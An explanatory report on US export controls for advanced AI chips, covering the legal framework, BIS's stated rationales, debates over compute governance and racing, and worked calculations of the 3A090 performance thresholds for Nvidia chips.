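# US export controls on advanced AI chips and models: criteria, enforcement and effects on civilians and research

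## How US export controls work and why they reach AI chips

US export controls on advanced AI chips require companies to get a license from the US government before they send certain high-performance processors to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls and released the first version on 7 October 2022. That version covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised that version a year later. The latest version took effect on 19 November 2026 and also covers chips bound for some data centers that rent out computing power over a network.

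Some of these controls are narrow and apply only to a particular harmful use or user, such as a weapons program or a named military institute. Others are blanket controls, which cover every buyer in a country regardless of what the chips are for. US law often applies both to the same shipment.

### What the chips do

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Chips run text through the weights to predict the next word, measure the error, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one).

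For a model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text, that comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that people in the field still use for comparison, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in a long training run. A single H100 would need about 2,850 years. Sixteen thousand of them, with links fast enough to let them work on one model together, would need about 65 days.

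Running a finished model takes less arithmetic than training it, about two operations per weight for each token, but it takes a lot of memory. Four hundred billion weights at two bytes each fill 800 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy of the model occupies ten chips, and a service with millions of users needs many copies. The chips also have to read the weights from memory repeatedly as they produce text, so memory speed matters about as much as arithmetic speed. AI chips therefore carry stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, expensive and located beside the processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security placed separate export controls on some of this memory in December 2024.

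The number of chips matters a great deal. A laboratory with fifty H100s can do useful research and run small models, but it would take 57 years to complete the training run above.

### Who makes them

Few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and its main rival is AMD. Both are in California. Google and Amazon design their own and use them mostly in their own data centers. All four have their processors made by a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. A leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars, and its engineers need years of practice to make enough chips without defects. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC or a specialist packaging firm joins the processor and memory, and manufacturers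 such as Foxconn build the result into servers.

The foundries buy machines for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers of a chip from three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Chip designers use software from Synopsys and Cadence, which are also American. An AI chip may never pass through the United States, but American tools are used at nearly every stage of its design and production, and US jurisdiction over foreign-made chips is based on the use of those tools.

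### The legal machinery

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, after the previous export statute had lapsed and presidents had kept the regulations in force under emergency powers. The act gives the executive branch lasting authority over "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It also exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual duty to consult the public before making a rule. BIS can therefore issue an "interim final rule", which binds companies at once and is open to public comment afterwards. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule on remote access took effect the day it was published, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues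 Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Under the act, BIS maintains the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These apply to exports from the United States, to "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and to transfers to a new user or use within a foreign country. Whether a transaction needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use.

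The first step is to find the item on the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled product an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. A D in place of the A would mean software, and an E would mean technology, such as designs and know-how. Computers that contain the chips fall under 4A090. Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends on performance formulas.

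The EAR sort destination countries into groups. Group A:5 contains close allies. Group D contains countries of particular concern: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for US arms embargoes. China is in all three, and Hong Kong counts as China. Macau is not in D:5, but the chip rules treat it as if it were.

An export can require a license because of who receives it, wherever in the world the recipient is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and people to whom exporters may not send specified goods without a license, and it adds each one individually. A much broader test has also applied since November 2023. According to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023), controlled chips need a license when they go to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.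 This test covers a Chinese hospital chain as fully as a Chinese arms maker, so in substance it is a blanket control on Chinese companies, even when they operate outside China.

The intended use can also trigger a license requirement. An exporter needs a license even for products not on any control list if it knows they will go into nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or into certain missiles. Later rules extended this requirement to military users and supercomputers in China and some other countries.

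Under a license requirement, a seller may export only with government approval. The seller applies, and BIS decides together with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy for that kind of application. Under a presumption of denial, the agencies refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they judge the facts without a presumption either way. BIS can thus greatly change how applications are judged without changing the license requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this for certain chips bound for China and Macau, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The EAR also contain license exceptions, which let a seller ship without an application if the transaction meets set conditions.

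Many of these duties begin only when a company has "knowledge" of the forbidden destination, user or use. The EAR define knowledge broadly to include awareness of a high probability, which BIS can infer when a company disregards warning signs or deliberately avoids learning the facts. But a seller with no warning signs does not break a rule that depends on knowledge, even if the chips reach a forbidden destination or user, so anyone who wants to divert chips has a reason to hide warning signs from the seller.

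### How US law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

By default, the EAR cover goods that are in the United States or originated there. That excludes a processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a Taiwanese company ships to Shenzhen. One extension, the *de minimis* rule, covers foreign products when controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value, normally 25 percent, but a chip made in Taiwan may contain very little such content.

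The foreign direct product rule closes the gap. *De minimis* concerns how much controlled American content a product contains, while the direct product rule concerns the American technology or software used to make it, according to TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company's guide for exporters. The guide counts eleven types of direct product rule as of October 2026. The one for advanced computing has three conditions, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*.

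The first condition concerns how the chip was made, and a chip can meet it in two ways. Either the chip is the direct product of specified technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, or it comes from a plant whose equipment is the direct product of such American technology or software. The plant itself need not be American. One "major component" is enough, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines that as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A plant therefore qualifies if it has even one American inspection machine that is essential to production, and advanced foundries have many.

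The second condition is that the chip or computer falls under 3A090, 4A090 or a few related entries. This version of the rule therefore does not cover an ordinary phone processor from the same production line.

The third concerns where the product is going. Under the 2024 text, someone had to know that the chip was going to certain D-group countries, or to a company anywhere that was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 widened this to the whole world. BIS formally withdrew most of that rule in November 2026 but, as Morrison Foerster point out, kept the worldwide scope, so accounts from before 2025 are out of date on this point. A Taiwanese server going to Japan is now subject to the EAR, but its destination still does not trigger a license requirement, because jurisdiction and the license requirement are separate.

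The Entity List version of the rule covers far fewer buyers than the advanced computing version, but far more products. BIS first used it against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and in 2022 applied it to Chinese organizations in advanced computing, which carry a "footnote 4" on the list, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. For a footnote 4 organization, the rule covers any item that meets the technology condition. That includes almost everything a modern foundry can make for it, even chips far too weak to fall under 3A090.

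### One shipment, point by point

In a hypothetical example set in December 2026, a Malaysian-owned data center company in Malaysia orders a thousand servers with eight AI chips each. A Californian company designs the chip, TSMC makes it, the memory comes from South Korea, and a Taiwanese manufacturer assembles the servers.

The design files go first, from California to Taiwan. They are controlled technology under the E entries of the list, but the chip rules don't require a license to export them to Taiwan.

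*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires foundries and chip packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data center chip unless the designer has approved or authorized status or they can show otherwise by a permitted route. The presumption doesn't affect the Californian company, whose chip is openly a 3A090 product, but it makes it harder for a front company to pass off a Chinese AI chip as something harmless, because the foundry can no longer use ignorance as a defense. In November 2026 BIS cut back the permitted routes for designers that have a location or a parent company in a country where exports require a license.

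The Korean memory doesn't need a license for shipment to Taiwan, though it would for shipment to China. Once the manufacturer builds the chips into servers, the servers are controlled computers and remain subject to the EAR through the direct product rule.

The next step, the shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia, is legally a reexport. Before 19 November, its destination would not have made a license necessary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require a license, because BIS sees a higher risk there that legally sold chips will be diverted to buyers who are not allowed to have them. If the buyer were the Malaysian branch of an American cloud company, the seller would only have to meet reporting conditions.

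The seller must also find out who the buyer is. The sale needs a license if the buyer is on the Entity List. It also needs one if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen, even if the servers are going to Norway. Some companies doubted that this headquarters test still applied after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. BIS confirmed that it did in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) traces to those companies' questions.

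Next, the seller has to consider the buyer's customers. BIS held in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule attaches the control to the hardware instead. Shipping the servers requires a license if the seller knows that the data center will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.

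After delivery, the Malaysian company may need its own license if it resells the servers or signs up a large Chinese customer, even though it has never exported anything from the United States.

At most of these points, the result depends on which country the chips are going to or where a company is headquartered. Only the Entity List check and the older rules on weapons and military use concern a particular user or harm.

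### The changes in order

Executive Order 14434, of 29 September 2026, directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, so the newest official documents use that term. The order left existing regulations and the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The "advanced SI semiconductors" in the November rule are therefore advanced AI chips, and the term does not imply a machine more intelligent than people.

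- 7 October 2022: BIS requires licenses for advanced AI chips, and computers that contain them, bound for China.
- October 2023: BIS revises the performance tests, adds more countries and introduces the headquarters test.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights, and the separate rule for foundries.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
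- 15 January 2026: Certain chips for China and Macau move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms, on the eve of June, that the headquarters test still applies worldwide.
- 19 November 2026: BIS adds the remote access control and five more countries, tightens the foundry rule and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

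## The reasons the US government gives for the controls

In September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued the first chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described a change in the aim of US export controls. The United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the country must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced processors and memory chips. He also said that year's restrictions on Russia had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He argued from this that export controls could harm an adversary as well as keep dangerous items away from it.

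BIS's own reasons start from particular harms, which call for a different kind of control than the aim of gaining the largest possible lead over China. To keep chips out of a nuclear weapons laboratory, for example, the government can control that laboratory and the companies that buy for it. But every capable Chinese company affects the size of the lead, because its engineers, models and chips all add to what China can do.

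### From weapons to AI models

In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to limit China's access to chips for military uses and surveillance. It believed China's armed forces were using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up decisions, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It also believed that weapons designers were using them for calculations on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and that the state was using AI to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

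The rule nevertheless covered every buyer in China. BIS already had narrower controls. Between 2015 and 2021 it had put 28 Chinese organizations of concern on the Entity List, four of them for involvement with supercomputers that it linked to nuclear explosive work. It thought these controls were becoming less effective because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between the armed forces and civilian research and industry. Controls on weapons work generally depend on knowing what a product is for, and fusion makes that harder to tell. BIS made this argument about Americans who help Chinese factories produce advanced chips, but it applies just as well to someone selling a processor to a Chinese university.

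In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the argument that China could train advanced AI models on the chips, then use the models to design better weapons and surveillance systems. BIS also described its approach as "calibrated", meaning that it did not want to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade. The Export Control Reform Act treats technological leadership as part of national security, so a company can present a complaint about lost sales as a security argument.

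By January 2025, BIS was worried about misuse of AI by people well beyond the Chinese military. In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS relied on assessments by the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that AI could make it easier for people without expertise to develop weapons of mass destruction. Its example was a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives an amateur protocols and helps troubleshoot them. BIS also cited offensive cyber operations as a risk. It described benefits to health care, education and food supply as well, which it wanted trusted buyers to share.

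Sullivan still held his earlier aim. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), he said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models (the most capable ones) in the United States and closely allied countries.

### Commercial aims since 2025

The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and US allies, according to Morrison Foerster. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that critics also said the rule would push countries toward "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes, so China would win the customers the United States turned away.

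In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of the H200, a more capable successor to Nvidia's H100. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect the next month, it referred in its background section to America's "technological superiority" and leadership in AI, but named no weapon, cyberattack or surveillance system there. Several conditions protect American customers. For example, an exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any US order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for the United States. Controls on military buyers still apply, and the Chinese customer must screen who uses the chips remotely. But BIS did not explain in the background section why the risks behind its earlier presumption of denial had become acceptable.

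The government also stood to collect tariff revenue. The rule requires an American laboratory to test the chips before they go to China, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States first. They would then presumably incur a 25 percent tariff, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff applies to chips within the same performance thresholds as the licensing change.

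In the remote access rule of November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) again named particular harms: weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation". The last two were not in the earlier lists, and this one omits surveillance of citizens, which was prominent in 2022. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, because it did not think they posed the same threat. A data center therefore needs a license to rent a large volume of chips to a Chinese company for drug research, but not for recommending videos. When it announced the rule, BIS added a commercial aim, to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology.

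The table compares the harms and aims in BIS's opening statement of reasons for each rule.

| Harm or aim | Oct 2022 | Oct 2023 | Jan 2025 | Jan 2026 | Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Other military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as a license condition | Yes |
| Surveillance or rights abuses | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Cyber operations | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
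| Weapons made by non-experts | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Algorithmic theft, disinformation | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| US technological leadership | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the announcement |
| Chip supply for US buyers | – | – | – | Yes | – |

### The argument for denying chips

BIS's statements and Sullivan's speech together imply an argument with four premises:

1. Computing power limits how capable a country's AI can be.
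2. Capable AI makes the named harms possible, or worse.
3. Denying chips reduces the target's computing power by enough, and for long enough, to matter.
4. The gain to the United States exceeds the cost.

The historical record strongly supports a link between computing power and capability. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call computing power a key determinant of what a model can do, and cite an estimate that the amount used to train the top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years. The main objection is that developers keep getting the same capability from less computing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that now occupies 16,000 H100s for 65 days would need about 1,800 of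 them in two years at the low end of that range, or fewer than 300 in one year at the high end.

The reply to this objection is that better methods also help whoever has more chips. If American and Chinese laboratories both learn to train ten times more efficiently, the side with five times as many chips is still ahead. So the objection is serious if the aim is to keep China below a fixed level of danger, but much weaker against Sullivan's aim of a relative lead. The reply assumes that the leader learns the new methods about as quickly as its rival.

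Chips contribute to different harms in different ways. A nuclear weapons designer can use fast chips directly for simulations, without any AI model. To cause harm with a finished model, a user needs enough chips to run it. Barnett estimates that training takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 processors, while a single cluster of a few can run the trained model. Someone who obtains a dangerous model may therefore need very little hardware to misuse it. But a small cluster can't support a surveillance system that reads a billion people's messages, and a large hacking campaign may need many copies of a model running at once. BIS appears to have considered this in November 2026, when it aimed the remote access rule at volumes of computing that can train or run advanced models.

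Another objection is that the government should control harmful uses directly, because most computing harms nobody. BIS answers that, because of military-civil fusion, a seller often can't tell what the chips are for. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous capabilities can't catch dangers nobody has thought of, which is another reason to look at computing power. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a government can count it before anyone trains the model. Using it also restricts harmless projects, and the recommender exemption covers only one kind of these.

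Whether the controls deny China enough computing power depends on how many chips still get through. Critics in Congress saw renting chips as the largest gap in the controls. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Representative Michael Lawler of New York said that renting through the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" them. The administration responded with the November 2026 rule, which is too recent for any evidence of its effect.

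A buyer who expects a control can stock up beforehand. When companies complained in 2023 that the first rule had come too suddenly, BIS answered that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The risk of stockpiling is a good reason to act fast, but it also means that a control takes effect only gradually, as existing stocks run down or become obsolete, giving the target time to develop replacements.

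The official case is weakest on whether the benefits of the controls justify the burdens. Companies told BIS in 2023 that the rules were so complicated that some firms would stop legitimate sales to be safe, and a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would take the business. BIS replied that it shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage and had narrowed some provisions, but that security came first. In the January 2026 rule, BIS's estimate of the burden covered paperwork, including about 100 more license applications a year. A defender can fairly answer that nobody knows how to put a price on a more effective nuclear weapon. But if the benefit can't be quantified, an official can justify almost any burden, and the same difficulty applies when the government relaxes a control for commercial reasons.

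### Three different safety claims

People who worry about dangerous AI sometimes support chip controls for reasons that BIS did not list. They may argue that controls prevent misuse, allow more time for safety work, or help bring about an international agreement. A policy that serves one of these aims can harm another.

The US government says the controls prevent misuse. This claim is most plausible for large state projects such as weapons design and mass surveillance. It is weaker for the case BIS described in 2025 of an amateur with a chemistry model, because that person could be in any country and needs few chips. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Chip controls can make such a model harder to train, but they do little once it is public.

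The claim about time is that a country with a large lead can slow down, test its models and fix their faults before its rival catches up. Barnett accepts part of this reasoning, since a state that slows down alone "risks falling behind rivals". Leading laboratories have also accepted part of it. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind argued together at the World Economic Forum that they could not slow down because China would not.

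However, a lead over China improves safety only if someone uses the extra time for safety work. Sullivan wanted the lead to be as large as possible, and a government with that aim will never think it has months to spare. American companies also compete with each other, so a laboratory that is a year ahead of China but a month ahead of its nearest American rival has only a month to use, unless the government or an agreement among companies slows both. The export controls don't impose such a slowdown, so the claim about time depends on separate domestic rules.

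Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, treat export controls as one part of a global "Compute Pause Button". Under an international agreement, governments would limit training runs and enforce the limit through chip registries, production caps, limits built into the hardware, and inspections. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, analyzes a similar regime, in which states put all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and check on one another. He mainly wants to keep that option open. The chips are easier to find while production stays concentrated and a fairly small number of large data centers hold most of them.

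Export controls might help by giving governments practice in tracking chips, or by giving Washington something to trade. But they could also do harm by pushing chips onto the black market, where smugglers leave few records and inspectors may never find them. If China responds by building a separate supply chain, chips will also be harder to track, because tracking depends on a concentrated supply chain. Selling an H200 to a registered Chinese data center might therefore reduce America's lead but still leave future inspectors a better record than a smuggled chip would.

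The bargaining value of the controls also depends on what Washington trades them for. ABC News reported that Trump suggested in November 2026 that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. Megaspeed is a Singapore company under investigation over chips diverted to China. If a president times controls to protect a trade truce, he has less to offer in return for limits on dangerous AI training.

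### The case that denial speeds up the race

Alvin Graylin, a technology researcher at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former budget official for the US intelligence agencies, think the whole strategy of denial is mistaken. They argue that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed during three years of tightening controls, and that denial may have helped narrow it by forcing China to build cheaper and more self-sufficient technology. They point to OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

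The OpenRouter figures show that developers like Chinese models, which is a setback for the aim of spreading American technology. They are weaker evidence about the US lead, because developers often choose a model for its price. A narrowing gap also doesn't prove that the controls failed, since it might have narrowed faster without them. A later section uses the evidence on Chinese models and chips to assess whether the controls failed.

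The claim about self-sufficiency has better support. After Washington approved some H200 sales, Beijing discouraged its own laboratories from buying the chips, although they were better than the available Chinese ones, to steer demand to Chinese manufacturers. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that China is not in an all-out race for the most powerful AI. The facts fit equally well with the view that Beijing is willing to lose some time now so that it won't depend on American permission later. The controls gave Beijing a strong reason to want that independence, though probably not its first. BIS noted in 2022 that China was already developing advanced chips for weapons and had announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

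Beijing's response also weakens the commercial case for selling chips to China. If Chinese buyers turn away from American chips even when Washington allows their sale, relaxing the controls may not win back the Chinese market or restore China's dependence on American chips.

The dispute over racing is partly about whether China would hold back if the United States did. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that China already regulates AI more firmly than the United States does, and that Chinese developers had filed more than 700 models with the authorities by the end of 2025, as they must before offering them to the public. They add that in June 2026 Amodei himself endorsed binding tests before release, with government power to block unsafe models. The Chinese filings show that a government can review models without stopping its industry. But developers can undergo a security assessment before release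 and still make their models more capable quickly, so the filings don't establish that Beijing would limit how powerful those models become.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also want the two countries to cooperate "where the stakes are shared". A government will probably be less willing to open its data centers to inspectors from a country that is trying to keep chips out of them. But Graylin and Rosenwasser name no safety talks that failed because of the chip controls. Barnett lists the refusal of international verification among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, but does not attribute that refusal to export controls.

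## Which chips are controlled: the performance thresholds

ECCN 3A090, the control list entry for advanced AI chips, classifies processors by how much arithmetic they can do. An exporter calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density from its specifications and compares them with fixed thresholds. The buyer's identity and purpose do not matter at this stage. The type of chip hardly matters either, because the entry covers graphics processors, reprogrammable chips and custom AI designs.

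### The formulas and the cut-offs

The first formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

An AI chip spends most of its time on one step, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. MacTOPS is the number of these steps, in trillions, that the chip could theoretically perform each second at its peak. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so the speed on the datasheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

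Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so its score is about the same for both. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a chip scores 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. When the scores differ, the highest counts. Exporters must also use the chip's "dense" speed. Nvidia often advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros.

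The second formula is:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area is in square millimeters and includes only logic dies (pieces of silicon that compute) with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced factories have made for about a decade. Designers therefore can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an old production line.

A data center chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

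| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

These cut-offs come from the entry that BIS published in February 2025. The November 2026 rule amended the control list again, but Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes includes no new cut-offs. Paragraph .b covers weaker chips. Data center chips in that paragraph can qualify for the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) license exception, under which the exporter notifies BIS instead of applying for a license.

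In 2022 BIS also set a much lower threshold, listing chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations a second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Many phones now exceed that. This listing requires a license mainly for exports to countries under anti-terrorism controls, such as Iran and North Korea, and does not by itself restrict sales to China.

### Four Nvidia chips

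Nvidia rates the A100, its leading data center chip of 2020, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is 156 trillion multiply-and-add steps, so the chip's TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Its die measures 826 square millimeters, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.0. Both figures are just above the thresholds, which are 4,800 for TPP and 5.92 for density.

The same steps for the other chips, starting from Nvidia's dense speeds, give:

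| Chip | Speed × bit length = TPP | TPP ÷ die area = density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 | Below every line |
| B300 | 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 | 60,000 ÷ about 1,600 = about 37 | 3A090.a |

The B300, which Nvidia began shipping in 2025, shows why the rule uses a chip's highest TPP. Nvidia designed it to be especially fast with 4-bit numbers, which many companies now use to run finished models. At 8 bits it performs about 5,000 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 40,000, lower than its 4-bit score.

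### The 2022 test and the chips that passed it

The first version of 3A090, in October 2022, used the same figure of 4,800 but controlled a chip only if it could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting memory. A chip with slower links was not controlled under 3A090, however powerful it was.

Link speed matters because chips that train a model together must exchange intermediate results many times a second, and they sit idle if the data arrives late. The A100's links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

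Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it added the H800, an H100 with its links slowed from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. Both kept the full AI arithmetic speed of the originals. For several months, a Chinese company could therefore buy an H800, with a TPP of almost 16,000, without a license, but needed one to buy an A100, with a TPP of 4,992.

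Slower links hindered these buyers somewhat, but not greatly. The fast links connect the chips, usually eight, inside one server. Data moves between servers over a network several times slower, and anyone training a large model already has to work around that. Engineers could divide the work so that the chips communicated less, or send data while the chips were still calculating. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s.

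### The 2023 test and the H20

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed link speed from the test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. One reason BIS gave for changing the text of 3A090 was "to simplify the calculations required". It had consulted its technical advisory committees at length about the new parameters.

The density test blocks a different workaround, splitting a large chip into smaller ones. If TPP were the only test, a designer could split an H100 into four chips, each with a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could use the four together. But each chip would still have a density of 19.4, so it would fall into 3A090.a under the 2023 test. The density test doesn't apply below a TPP of 1,600, but to get below that level the designer would have to split the H100 into ten chips, each with a TPP of 1,582. Ten small chips need more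 packaging and many more connections than one large one, and they lose time passing data between them.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which went on sale in China in 2024. It uses the same 814-square-millimeter die as the H100, with most of its computing power disabled. At a TPP of 2,400, a die of that size would have a density of 2.95, well over the limit of 1.6 that applies from 2,400 up, so the chip would fall under 3A090.b. Below 2,400 the density limit is 3.2, which a die this large can't reach. The most powerful chip of this size that can be sold without a license therefore has a TPP just under 2,400. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, and a 1.4 percent increase would have made it a controlled chip.

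The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, so the new test forced Nvidia to give up far more performance than the old one had. But because the new test didn't count link speed, the company could restore it to the full 900 gigabytes a second. Nvidia also gave the H20 more and faster memory than the original H100. BIS later wrote directly to Nvidia to require a license for the H20, without changing the cut-offs.

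### Memory

The H20's memory can deliver about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. This bandwidth largely determines how fast a chip can generate text for one user, but total processing performance (TPP) doesn't include it.

To produce each token, a chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. The H20 can do that at most 57 times a second (4,000 ÷ 70) and the H100 at most 48 times. For a single conversation, the H20, which BIS left uncontrolled, is therefore about a fifth faster than the banned H100.

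The H20 loses this advantage when it serves many conversations at once. A chip then reads each weight once and uses it for all of them, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. On the same simple assumptions, which ignore the memory that each conversation takes up, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous conversations, and its maximum output is nearly seven times higher. The H100 is also nearly seven times faster at reading a long prompt, which is mostly arithmetic. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for some ways of running a finished model. Those uses have become more important as models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

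The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) placed a separate control on high-bandwidth memory. Paragraph 3A090.c covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter of its package or stack. A typical stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, delivers 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimeters, or about 7.4 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. Ordinary graphics memory delivers less than 1. The threshold therefore falls in a wide gap between the two kinds of memory, and a manufacturer would find it hard to design a useful high-bandwidth stack just below it.

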